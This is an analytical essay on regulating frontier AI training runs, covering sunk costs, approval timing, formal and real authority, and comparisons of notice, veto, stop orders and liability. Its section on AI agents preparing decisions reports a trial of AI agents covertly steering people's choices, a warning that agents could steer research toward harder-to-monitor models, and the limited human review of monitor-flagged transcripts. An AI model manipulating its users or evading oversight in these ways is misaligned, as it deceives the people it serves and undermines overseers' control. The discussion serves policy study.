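If the probability of disaster is between 0.55% and 0.85%, the run isn't worth starting but is worth finishing. The width of this range is the money already spent divided by the damage from a disaster, here $6 billion ÷ $2,000 billion, or 0.3 percentage points. A developer can widen the range by spending faster. If it had already spent $9 billion, the regulator would approve the run at any risk up to 1%. The prospect of forced approval therefore gives a developer a reason to spend quickly, which is the opposite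 of the effect of hold-up.

For a run of today's size, the range is tiny. If a developer has spent $300 million on a $500 million run, and a disaster would cost $2,000 billion, the range is 0.015 percentage points wide. The effect becomes serious when a refusal would waste much more than one run. *The Closing Window* expects a similar effect in politics. It notes that current data-centre construction assumes continued progress, and argues that the visible drawbacks of restraint will grow as the economy, the military and daily life come to depend on AI. The paper argues from incentives, without measurements, and doesn't model approval by a regulator.

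A late refusal also leaves a partly trained model, and *The Closing Window* calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Suppose a run has a 1% chance of disaster, and stopping it partway leaves a fifth of that risk because someone might steal the partly trained model. Stopping would cost society $4 billion in expected damage, while finishing would cost $3 billion. The regulator would then approve a run that should be refused according to the table.

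When the regulator decides after the money is spent, developers may invest too little or too much, depending on the run and on what they expect from the regulator. A developer will pass up a run worth starting if it thinks refusal or costly new conditions are too likely. A regulator that fears blame is more likely to cause this underinvestment. A developer will start a run that isn't worth starting if the run will later be worth finishing and it expects the regulator to consider only the remaining costs and benefits. This overinvestment is more likely when the regulator weighs everyone's interests but decides late.

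### Deciding early

An early decision reduces both errors. If the risk is 0.1%, the developer risks only the $0.2 billion cost of its application, and if it is 0.8%, the regulator sees a $5 billion loss and refuses.

Several legal proposals would have the outside body make at least part of its decision before training. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes licensing that covers training itself, with developers making a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) before development starts. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) compares licences for release with licences for development and argues that licensing only release may be too late, because someone could steal or leak the model first. It would limit licensing to the highest-risk activities. Both arguments support an earlier decision, though neither relies on sunk cost.

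The drawback is that an early decision rests on forecasts. Suppose there is a 20% chance that mid-run tests will reveal a 2% risk instead of 0.1%, so the average risk at the start is 0.48%. If early approval were final, society would expect to gain $1.4 billion. If the regulator could still stop the run after $6 billion had been spent, society would expect to gain 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 6 = $6 billion. Giving up the power to stop the run late would cost society the difference, $4.6 billion. Keeping that power wouldn't deter the developer either, since the 20% chance of a stop is far below the 49.6% needed to deter it. There is a good case for keeping a late stop if the regulator uses it rarely and only on new evidence.

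*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that the regulator approve a plan for safe and secure training before training starts, write the requirements for release while it is under way, and make a final certification decision afterwards. This lets the regulator use what people learn during the run, but the developer pays for much of the training before it knows the standard its model must meet.

### Binding criteria

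If the regulator publishes binding criteria in advance, a developer that can meet them is less likely to be refused. The developer may also learn from them which findings would trigger a late stop. It is unclear how much a regulator can credibly promise.

*Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) models companies that build AI agents on someone else's platform. In the model, a rival platform that the developers might move to can commit to recognising a record of an agent's past work, because the rule covers a short list of items that others can check. Their current platform can't fully commit to its future fees, which depend on computing costs, congestion, safety incidents and demand. It sets those fees after seeing what the developers have invested, so the hold-up problem remains. By analogy, a regulator could commit to which tests count and what scores they require, but probably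 not to how it would respond to every surprise.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, go furthest in modelling a standard that limits someone's veto. They study AI agents that act inside a person's online account, for example by shopping or booking travel. The model has three parties: the user, the company that provides the agent, and the platform that hosts the account. It works as follows:

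1. A rule settles who controls automated use of the account.
2. Each party makes an investment that it can't recover. The user sets up workflows, the agent provider adapts its software, and the platform maintains security and infrastructure.
3. The parties bargain over the value they create together, minus the expected harm from automation. The formula for dividing it gives more to parties with better alternatives.

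Under platform control, the platform can block the agent if bargaining fails, leaving the user and the agent provider unable to produce anything. Under user control, the two can still produce something together, and a sixth of that fallback value is added to each one's payoff. The user and the agent provider therefore invest at least as much as under platform control, and usually more. Safety remains a problem because the agent provider receives only a third of the benefit from reducing harm.

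Zhang and Xu propose certification. If an agent's expected harm is below a published limit, the platform can't block it merely because it is automated. If the harm is above the limit, the platform keeps its veto. When the limit is demanding but worth meeting, the agent provider invests just enough to meet it. If the limit is too strict, the provider doesn't try to meet it, and the platform keeps its veto. A lenient limit allows too much harm. Zhang and Xu also recognise that real tests will pass some unsafe agents and fail some safe ones, so they recommend monitoring and suspension for unsafe agents that pass and appeals for safe agents that fail.

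Only a fairly narrow part of this carries over to training. If a developer knows before spending that meeting a standard will protect it from arbitrary refusal, it has less reason to hold back. The safety result doesn't carry over so easily. In the model, one investment makes an agent both more capable and less harmful, so relieving hold-up automatically lowers the harm, whereas spending more on a training run may make the resulting AI system more dangerous. The model also assumes that the certifier can measure harm, at least with some error, but a regulator must judge a planned run before the AI system exists. Unlike the platform in the model, a regulator normally doesn't share in the profits, and the strangers whom a disaster would hurt take no part in the bargaining.

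Promises about outcomes are particularly hard to keep. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models rules for pacing AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. If the regulator can't rule out that safety research is only half as productive as in the fitted model, no rule lets it promise both the scenario's risk ceiling and its deadline. Across ten versions of the safety technology, the ceiling's effect ranges from raising the chance of catastrophe by 24 percentage points to lowering it by 74. Floors that move computing into safety research early lower that chance in every version, by 15 to 71 points. This suggests that a regulator should find it easier to stand by criteria for what developers must do than by a guaranteed risk level and deadline.

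A regulator can instead bind itself to a procedure for adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that enlarges a technology and can't later shrink it. People learn whether the technology is harmful both by enlarging it and by waiting. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but cares too little about harm or too much about success. In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the size the regulator would choose, given what it knows, and charges the firm nothing below the cap. This rule gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows, because a firm stays below the cap only out of caution that also benefits society.

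Among rules with this guarantee, the cap is also the only one the regulator never has a reason to replace later, provided the technology comes in a finite number of sizes. The regulator may end up replacing other rules because the firm changes its pace to influence the regulator, because the regulator rules out a possibility it was guarding against, or because the regulator loses the incentive to follow through as the technology grows. But the firm in this model doesn't sink money before it learns the cap, so the result shows that a regulator would stick to such a rule, not whether a developer would spend $6 billion under a cap that might stop rising.

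### Time limits

Waiting for a decision costs the developer money even if the regulator approves the run. If each month of delay cost $0.5 billion, an invented figure, a twelve-month wait would use up the developer's whole $5.9 billion gain. A deadline for the regulator limits this loss and makes it easier to plan for.

The available evidence comes from medicines. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after a law began charging drug companies fees, while approvals rose. Fees can pay for more reviewers, so this is at best weak evidence that deadlines alone shorten reviews. A 9.9-month review would still cost the developer in the example about $5 billion.

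A strict deadline is most harmful when worrying evidence appears near the end of the review. The regulator must then either refuse a run that may be safe or approve one it doesn't understand. The regulator could have a right to suspend the deadline when new evidence of danger appears, but developers would have to plan for that delay, and a regulator short of staff might use the right just to get more time for its review.

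### Compensation for refusal

A government could also refund part of what the developer loses when the regulator stops a run. Refunding the full $6 billion would remove the developer's fear of refusal, but it would also encourage runs with an expected loss to society. Suppose there is a 90% chance that mid-run tests will reveal the 2% risk. With a full refund, the developer expects to gain $0.59 billion, so it starts the run. Society as a whole expects to lose $4.5 billion, because the refund only passes the wasted money on to taxpayers.

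A partial refund can do better. In the earlier case, starting was worthwhile for society if the chance of a justified stop was below 60%, but the developer would start only if it was below 49.6%. A refund of about $2.1 billion would raise the developer's limit to 60%. A real regulator couldn't calculate the amount so precisely, and it would have to check the developer's claims about how much it had spent and couldn't recover.

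Compensating developers for blocked runs leaves the regulator legally free to act on new evidence, but may make it reluctant to do so. If the compensation came from its own budget, the regulator would have a reason to approve a dangerous run. Paying from a general public fund would weaken that pressure. The government could also deny compensation to a developer that had hidden signs of danger.

### Hardware with other uses

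In Klein and colleagues' example, the printer loses less if another publisher will pay well for the press. They use this to explain why book publishers generally don't own presses while newspaper publishers do. Book publishers can wait for a press and use one anywhere in the country, but newspaper publishers need one nearby at once.

Chips that can serve customers or train other models are more like the book press. Suppose $4 billion of the $6 billion pays for chip time that the developer hasn't yet used and could sell at full value. Then only $2 billion is sunk, and the developer goes ahead if it thinks the chance of refusal is below about 74.7%, up from 49.6%. Forced approval also becomes less likely. Finishing the run now uses $8 billion of resources that have value elsewhere. At a 0.8% chance of disaster, finishing would lose society $3 billion, so the regulator refuses.

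Reusable hardware therefore reduces both errors without limiting the regulator's power to respond to new evidence. The developer still can't recover the chip time already used or the staff's work, and reusable hardware helps only while customers want the capacity. If an AI accident caused both the refusal and a fall in demand, the chips would lose value just when the developer needed to sell them. The developer might also use the chips for another dangerous run, which the regulator would have to judge too.

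## Giving the decision to someone who knows enough to make it

A regulator that decides at the right moment can still decide badly if it doesn't understand the run. The developer's staff know how the trial runs went and which safety problems they couldn't fix, while the regulator knows mostly what they tell it. The regulator can therefore have what economists call formal authority, the right to decide, while the developer has real authority, actual control over the outcome.

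In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) model how this happens. A principal hires an agent to look for projects and carry one out. Their examples include a board and its managers, a thesis adviser and a student, and a supranational authority and a country. None involves AI, so treating the regulator as the principal and the developer as the agent is an inference.

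### The model

There are at least three possible projects, and at first nobody can tell them apart. Some are bad enough that neither party would pick one blindly, and doing nothing gives both parties zero. The regulator's favourite project is worth B to the regulator, and the developer's favourite is worth b to the developer. Two numbers between 0 and 1 measure congruence, the extent to which their interests agree:

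- If the developer's favourite goes ahead, the regulator gets αB.
- If the regulator's favourite goes ahead, the developer gets βb.

The parties then act as follows:

1. A contract gives one of them formal authority.
2. Both investigate. The developer learns what every project is worth with probability e, which costs it g(e), and otherwise learns nothing. The regulator learns the same with probability E, at its own cost. Each increase in probability costs more than the last.
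3. The party without formal authority tells the other as much as it likes.
4. The party with formal authority picks a project, or none.

If the regulator can overrule the developer, it picks its own favourite whenever it is informed. If only the developer is informed, the regulator approves what the developer proposes. The developer's expected gain is

Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

If the regulator can't overrule it, an informed developer picks its own favourite, and an uninformed one accepts the regulator's suggestion. Its expected gain is

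eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

The developer works harder until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. Writing g′(e) for the cost of that last bit of effort, this gives

with overruling: (1 − E)b = g′(e)

without overruling: (1 − βE)b = g′(e)

If the regulator can overrule the developer, the developer gains from its work only if the regulator hasn't become informed, which has probability 1 − E. If the regulator can't overrule it, the developer gains whenever its work succeeds, but then gives up the βb it might have got from the regulator's suggestion.

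For example, let g(e) = e²/2, so that g′(e) = e, and let b = 1, E = 0.4 and β = 0.5. The developer's effort is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 if the regulator can overrule and 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 if it can't. These figures hold E fixed. In the full model, a regulator that can't overrule also investigates less, which raises the developer's effort further.

In exchange for the developer's extra effort, the regulator gives up control when both parties are informed and disagree. With the right to overrule, the regulator's choice prevails 40% of the time. Without it, the regulator's choice prevails only when it is informed and the developer is not, which happens 8% of the time. But the chance that any project goes ahead rises from 76% to 88%. Before its own costs, the regulator expects 0.4B + 0.36αB with overruling and 0.08B + 0.8αB without, so giving up the right is better for the regulator only if α is above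 about 0.73. The table repeats the calculation for other values of E.

| Chance that the regulator is informed (E) | Effort with overruling | Effort without overruling | Congruence (α) above which the regulator gains by giving up the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.86 |

A well-informed regulator discourages the developer's effort most, but it also needs that effort least. Aghion and Tirole likewise conclude that a principal should keep the decisions it knows most about.

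More freedom doesn't always produce more effort. Suppose the developer already knows of a project that is worth 0.7 to it and harms the regulator. If the regulator can't overrule it, the developer gains only 0.3 more by finding its favourite project, so its effort is 0.3 instead of 0.6. Aghion and Tirole discuss this possibility in a footnote and suggest banning the harmful project beforehand, or giving the principal a veto if the harm only comes to light later. A developer with a profitable but dangerous design ready to train is in much the same position as the developer in this example.

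*Employee Initiative and Managerial Control* (Rantakari, 2010) goes further and finds that formal delegation is never best. In its model, a manager and an employee each develop an idea, and the manager picks one. If the manager has no good ideas, the employee offers pet projects, knowing the manager will approve them anyway. If the manager has a decent idea, the employee must beat it, and so works harder on what the manager values. If the manager gets too involved, the employee stops trying. The result assumes that the employee is at least as efficient as the manager at producing ideas, which is plausible when the employee is a developer and the manager is a regulator. But a regulator doesn't design training runs, so it would need something else for the developer's proposal to beat, such as a safer design that it has already approved.

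### Approval without understanding

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a regulator that has learned nothing approves whatever the developer proposes, because the developer's preferred project is worth αB to the regulator on average. Refusing is worth nothing, and picking another project blindly could be disastrous.

This assumes that the developer's favourite project is, on average, better for the regulator than no project, which is doubtful for training runs. In the earlier example, a run with a 0.1% chance of disaster was worth $9 billion to society, and a run with a 1% chance cost society $9 billion. A regulator that can't tell which of these it has been shown should approve if it thinks the safer run is more likely, and refuse otherwise. An uninformed regulator can therefore end up refusing every run as well as approving every run.

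An uninformed regulator can do better if the developer has evidence that others can check, which Aghion and Tirole call hard information. When one of the possible projects would harm the principal, she can withhold consent until the agent proves it isn't proposing that project. A developer's assurance that its model will be safe is soft information, because the regulator can't verify it.

The right to overrule can also make the developer less open. Suppose the developer has information that would make the regulator's investigation easier, and nobody can force it to share. The developer gets βb if the regulator becomes informed, and otherwise gets b with probability e, so it shares only if β is greater than e. In the example β is 0.5 and e is 0.6, so it doesn't share. If the regulator couldn't overrule it, the developer would share, because a better-informed regulator would help whenever the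 developer's own search failed. When their interests are close and sharing is burdensome, the right to overrule can instead make the developer more open. A legal duty to disclose would reduce the problem, at least for facts that the regulator knows to ask about.

Regulators may also lack real authority because they have too much to do. In Aghion and Tirole's model, each subordinate added to a manager's team makes the others harder to examine. She checks less and overrules them less often, so they work harder. A firm in this model does best when its managers are somewhat overloaded, because a busy manager can credibly promise not to interfere. This is poor advice for a regulator that cares more about external harm than about developers' effort.

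Urgency matters because investigation takes time. Suppose a project becomes obsolete after T months. Until then it earns the regulator B a month if it is the regulator's favourite and αB on average if it is the developer's. Waiting a month costs αB. If the regulator has a chance h of becoming informed in that month, waiting brings an expected gain of about h(1 − α)BT. It therefore approves without looking if

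α ≥ h(1 − α)T

If we ignore interest, the regulator doesn't investigate any project with a useful life of 16 months or less when α = 0.8 and h = 25%. At α = 0.5, the limit falls to four months. Competitors can overtake an AI model within a year, so a regulator that broadly trusts developers and takes into account the value lost to delay might rarely investigate. Aghion and Tirole suggest that an agent with a project the principal would dislike may propose it late to leave less time for review. A late proposal may therefore deserve more scrutiny.

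Aghion and Tirole also list lenient rules among the causes. They don't analyse them under that name, but one version of the model shows how they could work. The agent may start a project without permission, and the principal can stop it later at a cost. She does so only if the benefit exceeds that cost, so the agent gets its way on smaller matters.

A regulator that deals with many developers may knowingly let minor disagreements pass to protect its reputation for overruling only seriously harmful projects. This reputation encourages developers to search for good projects. Outsiders can't tell its approvals from those of a regulator that hasn't understood the proposals.

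Having several superiors can increase or reduce the agent's real authority. If n bodies share the benefit of a good decision, each gets only 1/n of it and may leave the investigating to the others. But if each extra bit of investigating is much harder than the last, several bodies that each do a little can learn more than one that does a lot. Bodies with different aims have more reason to check for themselves, and one of them is more likely to use a veto. However, the agent may be able to play them off against each other.

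Rewarding agents for results gives them more real authority too, because they find more good projects and the principal has less reason to check. Aghion and Tirole use this to explain why General Electric's headquarters managed its mature businesses through strict financial targets in the 1980s but was closely involved in its high-technology ones, where good targets were harder to set. A developer's record on catastrophic risk is even harder to measure, because a developer may take large risks for years without an accident, and this gives a regulator a reason to examine the training runs themselves.

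Even a regulator that knows the right decision needs a way to enforce it. *Disobedience and Authority* (Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník, 2006) models a manager who can learn the right action but can't carry it out herself, and whose only sanction is to dismiss the worker. The worker obeys only if dismissal would hurt him enough and she would be willing to go through with it. In the paper's survey data, workers who are costly to replace have more autonomy. A government that relied on one developer's models for its own work might have the same trouble enforcing a refusal to allow a training run.

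### How applicants shape what they propose

A developer that needs approval will choose and describe its runs with the regulator in mind. Economists have studied this behaviour in companies, where division managers ask headquarters for capital. Financial executives surveyed for *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* confirm that managers often try to build empires and lobby for funds. Headquarters responds with layers of approval, budgets for each division and corrections for biased information.

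Marino and Matsusaka (2005), in *Decision Processes, Agency Problems, and Information*, compare two ways for a firm's headquarters to handle project decisions. If it delegates them to managers, too many projects go ahead. If it keeps the right to reject projects, managers distort what they report about project quality. Which process is better depends on how far the managers' interests differ from the firm's, how good the information is and how risky the projects are.

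Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer's possible runs have a 0.1%, 0.8% or 1% chance of disaster, each equally often. They are worth $9 billion, −$5 billion and −$9 billion to society, respectively, and the developer would profit from all of them. If the developer decides alone, society loses $1.7 billion per run on average. Now suppose a regulator has a test that always catches the 1% run but can't tell the other two apart. The developer doesn't submit 1% runs, and the regulator approves the rest because they are worth $2 billion on average. Although the regulator never refuses an application, requiring its approval turns the average loss into a gain of $1.3 billion for each run the developer considers.

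Then the developer learns to adjust runs with a 1% risk just enough to pass the test, which lowers their real risk to 0.8%. Two-thirds of its applications now carry that risk, and approving the average application would cost society $0.3 billion. A regulator that noticed this would refuse them all, including the run worth $9 billion, unless it had a better test.

*The Capital Budgeting Process* (Harris and Raviv, 1996) explains companies' budgeting procedures as a response to the same problems of information and incentives. It finds that firms can invest too little when capital is very productive and too much when it isn't, though it doesn't give a simple rule for choosing approval over delegation. One plausible reason for these errors is that headquarters can't fully trust what managers report, so it adjusts their budgets less than it should. A regulator that discounts every developer's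 claims might similarly hold back the best runs and let through poor ones.

In *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998), headquarters delegates more when projects are expensive to investigate, because delegation saves that cost. It can do so because its preferences are similar to the managers'. This implies that approval is better than delegation when investigation is cheap or interests are far apart. Training runs are expensive to investigate, but the developer and the public may have very different interests in a dangerous one.

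A company can also delegate small projects and keep control of large ones. In *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets*, Malenko (2011) finds that this is best under certain conditions when headquarters can audit projects at a cost. The manager gets a spending account to pay for projects below a size limit. For training runs, a size limit would save the regulator's attention, but only to the extent that larger runs are more dangerous.

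### What fits a training run

In Aghion and Tirole's model, effort goes into finding out which project is best. A developer could put that effort into a more capable AI model or a safer one, and the theory doesn't predict which. The rise in effort from 0.6 to 0.8 is good if it helps the developer find safer designs. But if the developer's favourite project harms the public, so that α is negative, extra effort does more harm. With α = −0.5 and B = 1, a regulator that can't overrule the developer expects a payoff of 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.08 = −0.32. A regulator that keeps the right to overrule can refuse whenever it is uninformed, and expects 0.4. Aghion and Tirole accept that the danger of very bad decisions is a reason not to delegate fully.

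A regulator might be able to steer the developer's effort toward safety by tying approval to safety evidence that the regulator can check, because safety work would then improve the developer's chance of getting the run it wants. This is an inference from their treatment of hard information. The approach would work only if the evidence tracks the real risk.

In the model, an informed principal can also choose the project she prefers and have the agent carry it out. A regulator can usually only refuse, or approve with conditions. If it discovers that the developer has overlooked a safer design, it still needs the developer to build that design.

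Scrutiny doesn't always discourage effort. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as tax evasion, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking makes people behave better. Much of a regulator's work is of this kind, such as checking that a developer ran a required test or reported its computation honestly. Scrutiny is more likely to discourage effort when the regulator second-guesses which of several lawful designs is best.

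Aghion and Tirole's advice on what to delegate conflicts when applied to training runs. A principal should keep decisions that matter greatly to it and on which it can't trust the agent, which favours outside control of dangerous runs. But it should delegate decisions so novel that it has little expertise in them, which favours leaving frontier runs to developers. One solution is to divide the decision. They observe that company headquarters often delegate manufacturing and purchasing but keep long-term investments and choices that affect the rest of the firm. Similarly, a regulator could leave the design to the developer and decide only whether a dangerous run may start. It would still need enough expertise, and enough access to the company, to recognise a dangerous run.

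### When AI agents prepare the decision

The developer's own managers may also lose real authority over training runs. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use "handoff" for the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents inside the companies. The transfer covers the research, its review and the decisions, including go/no-go decisions such as whether to approve a costly pre-training run. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems and the tools that developers use to monitor them. They find that senior staff still make the go/no-go decisions, but warn that companies may soon start to delegate them.

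Most of their evidence is about work below that level. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, while people supervised and approved the work. In one project, AI agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction.

People see very little of this work directly. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' activity a week, and staff review about 50. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that those 50 are at most 0.0001% of the activity on the company's most-used internal platform. These shares suggest that managers will learn about much of the research through summaries written by AI. They don't measure how well managers decide on training runs, since nobody needs to read routine coding sessions to judge a pre-training plan.

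A manager who approves a run on an AI agent's recommendation, without understanding it, resembles the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's 1997 paper, which Pistillo and colleagues cite for this point. They also cite a trial in which each person's AI agent was covertly assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't report how often people would have chosen it anyway, so we can't tell from this figure how much the AI agents influenced them.

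An outside regulator would be one step further from the work than managers are. Suppose an AI agent proposes a run, and managers and the regulator each know enough to judge 40% of proposals, independently of each other. If both approve whatever they can't judge, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of proposals go through on the AI agent's recommendation alone. If each can judge only 10%, the share is 81%. Either share would be higher if the regulator relied on the managers' briefings, because both would tend to be unable to judge the same proposals.

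Aghion and Tirole's effort conditions may not apply to AI agents, which don't obviously weigh a private benefit against the effort of working. Congruence still matters, because an AI agent may pursue goals that its developer didn't intend. Pistillo and colleagues warn, based on reasoning rather than observed cases, that such an agent could approve wasteful safety experiments or steer research towards models that are harder to monitor.

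Developers already face pressure to remove human approvals. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. The company has said it may require people to approve certain decisions as AI takes on more of the research, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, it hasn't yet said which ones.

### Telling a working review from a formality

The number of refusals is a poor guide on its own to how well a review works. Aghion and Tirole warn that agents don't propose projects they expect the principal to reject, so a low count may mean the review is working. They suggest also looking at who benefits from the decisions and whom people in the organisation try to win over. The table applies these ideas, and some from Pistillo and colleagues, to the review of training runs.

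| What to look at | Sign of a working review | Sign of a formality | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to proposals | Developers drop or redesign risky runs before or during review | Proposals come out as they went in | The changes may be cosmetic |
| Source of information | The regulator checks the most important claims itself | It reads only the developer's summary | Its tests may miss the real danger |
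| Time spent | Riskier or stranger runs take longer | Every run takes the same short time | A long wait may just be a queue |
| Who benefits | Some decisions cost the developer money | Every decision suits the developer | Their interests may really agree |
| Decisions reserved for people | A published list, with every breach reported | No list, or no reports | People may sign without understanding |

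If a run is under way, how quickly someone acts on a warning also matters. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. But at 50 reviews a week, a surge of 5,000 warnings would take almost two years to clear, though a company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

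Pistillo and colleagues also propose planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the human reviewers override. US airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. The count would probably overstate how well reviewers do on real proposals, since they may take more care if they suspect a test.

The method suits frequent decisions better than rare ones. A regulator that judges only a handful of frontier runs a year might be tested on just five planted flaws. It could catch all five and still be unreliable, because a reviewer who catches 55% of flaws would catch all five about one time in twenty. The regulator could get more trials by planting flaws in separate parts of an application, such as a safety test result or a forecast of the model's capabilities.

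## Choosing between notice, approval, veto, stop order and liability

A regulator that understands a run still needs a legal power to act on what it knows. The law might entitle it only to notice of the run, or might let it prevent or halt the run. A court might also make the developer pay for harm afterwards. The choice between these instruments matters most when the regulator makes a mistake or doesn't answer in time.

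### The five instruments compared

Under a duty of notice, the developer must tell the regulator about a planned run but may then go ahead. Notice still matters because a regulator can't veto or stop a run it hasn't heard about. Liability is a duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Under strict liability the developer pays even if it was careful, and under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless.

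The table compares these two with the approval right, the veto and the stop order.

| Instrument | Who acts first | Who must prove what | If the outside body is silent | Likelier error | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Developer reports | Nobody has to prove the run safe or unsafe | Run goes ahead | Letting a bad run through | Little on size; less risk only if the developer fears publicity or a later stop |
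| Approval right | Developer applies | Developer must show that the run is safe enough | Run waits | Refusing or delaying a good run | Fewer and later runs, more testing, designs fitted to the test |
| Veto | Developer gives notice, then the outside body must object in time | Outside body must give grounds | Run goes ahead | Letting a bad run through when staff are short | Like approval, but weaker |
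| Stop order | Developer starts the run | Outside body must show danger | Run continues | Acting too late | Less investment if stops are unpredictable; faster spending if the developer expects to be too far along to stop |
| Liability | Developer carries out the run, then victims sue | Victims must prove harm and its cause, and sometimes carelessness | Victims can sue anyway | Letting through a run whose damage the developer couldn't pay for | Less risk, but only up to the limit of the developer's assets |

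A law can change some of these features. For example, it could require the developer to send a safety case with its notice, which would move much of the burden of proof to the developer even under a veto.

### What mistakes cost

In the example used so far, a run with a 0.1% chance of disaster is worth $9 billion to society, and a run with a 1% chance costs society $9 billion. Suppose nine of every ten proposed runs are good and one is bad. With no outside control, the average run yields, in billions of dollars,

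0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 9 = 7.2

Now suppose a regulator reviews every run before the developer spends anything. It wrongly refuses 10% of good runs and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones. The average becomes

0.9 × 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 9 = 7.11

The regulator blocks four-fifths of the bad runs, yet society is slightly worse off. Blocking those runs saves $0.72 billion per proposal, but refusing a tenth of the good runs costs $0.81 billion because good runs are much more common.

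The result changes if a bad run has a 5% chance of disaster, which raises its loss to society to $89 billion. The average is then −$0.8 billion without control and $5.51 billion with the same imperfect review. Even a regulator that misjudged 40% of good runs and 40% of bad ones would raise the average to $1.3 billion. With the original error rates, review is worthwhile if a bad run loses more than about $10.1 billion, which corresponds to about a 1.06% chance of disaster. People who agree on how competent a regulator is can therefore disagree about whether to have one if they expect different losses from bad runs.

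These figures assume that the regulator always answers. If it fails to answer for 30% of runs, those runs don't happen under an approval right, but they all go ahead under a veto. The table also includes a stop order that the regulator can use after the developer has spent $6 billion, assuming that a stopped run poses no further danger.

| Arrangement | Average gain if a bad run has a 1% chance of disaster | Average gain if it has a 5% chance |
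|---|---|---|
| No control | $7.20bn | −$0.80bn |
| Early review that always answers | $7.11bn | $5.51bn |
| Approval right, 30% silence | $4.98bn | $3.86bn |
| Veto, 30% silence | $7.14bn | $3.62bn |
| Stop order, same error rates | $6.09bn | $4.49bn |
| Stop order, refusing 2% of good runs and passing 5% of bad ones | $7.22bn | $6.82bn |

A regulator's silence should count as permission if the average unexamined run is worth doing, and as refusal if it isn't. In this example, silence should start to count as refusal when the bad run's chance of disaster reaches 4.6%. The table overstates the loss from silence under an approval right, because a real regulator would usually answer eventually and the developer would lose months instead of the whole run.

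A stop order wastes money that an early refusal would have saved, so it does worse than early review at the same error rates. It can do better if tests during the run give the regulator much more information. It also keeps developers from starting runs they know are bad, since they would face an 80% chance of losing $6 billion. The table leaves out this effect. If developers always knew which runs were bad, the stop order with the original error rates would yield $6.75 billion in both columns. By contrast, applying for early review costs so little that a developer might as well submit a run that it knows has a 1% chance of disaster.

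Regulators may not give the two errors equal weight. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whose decisions others will evaluate in hindsight. This regulator limits or delays approval when it is unsure what an innovation will do, even if it isn't waiting for new information. An approval right probably suits this habit best, because the regulator can delay without giving a reason, whereas under a veto it would have to object by a deadline.

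### Liability against regulation

Liability can work without anyone reviewing the run in advance. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for all of it, whether that party would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984) shows formally why neither is always better. A regulator with imperfect information sets the wrong requirements, while liability gives people too little incentive to take care when they might escape a suit or be unable to pay, so using both is generally better than using one.

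In the example, liability could separate good runs from bad without a regulator having to understand them, but only if the developer could pay large enough damages. Suppose the developer knows its run's chance of disaster and could pay up to $600 billion. It would expect to gain nothing from the 1% run (6 − 0.01 × 600 = 0) but $5.4 billion from the 0.1% run. If it could pay only the $100 billion assumed earlier, it would expect to gain $5 billion from the 1% run and $1 billion even from the 5% run, so it would go ahead with both.

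### Approval, withdrawal and liability in one model

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare liability with two kinds of regulation. In their model, a firm has a product that is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. There are two phases:

1. Before launch, the firm pays for tests whose results everyone can see. At any moment it can give up, keep testing or launch.
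2. After launch, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost until someone withdraws the product.

The best policy for society has three cut-offs for q, the probability that the product is good given the evidence so far. The firm should give up if q falls to s, launch if q rises to S, and withdraw the product if q later falls to z. But the firm earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it launches immediately and never withdraws.

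Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good product is worth 10 a year to society, a bad one costs society 20 a year, and the firm earns 6 a year from either. A good product then benefits other people by 4 a year. Much of the comparison depends on the size of this spillover.

Under liability, the firm pays damages for as long as a bad product stays on the market. Full damages would be 26 a year. The firm would then lose 20 a year from a bad product, as society does, but gain only 6 from a good one, so it would be too cautious. With damages of 18 a year, it would lose 12 from a bad product. Its gain and loss would then each be 60% of society's, so it would withdraw a bad product at the right time. Before launch, however, it would still give up on doubtful products too soon and launch promising ones too soon, because it pays for all the testing but receives only 60% of the value. Henry and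 colleagues show that whenever there is a spillover benefit, the best level of damages is below full compensation.

Under withdrawal regulation, the regulator orders the product off the market when the evidence gets bad enough, and the firm pays no damages. If the withdrawal point is the same as under liability, the firm keeps more of its income, so it tests doubtful products for longer. Delay costs the firm profit, but launching with stronger evidence should keep the product on the market longer, so the firm may launch early or late depending on which effect is larger.

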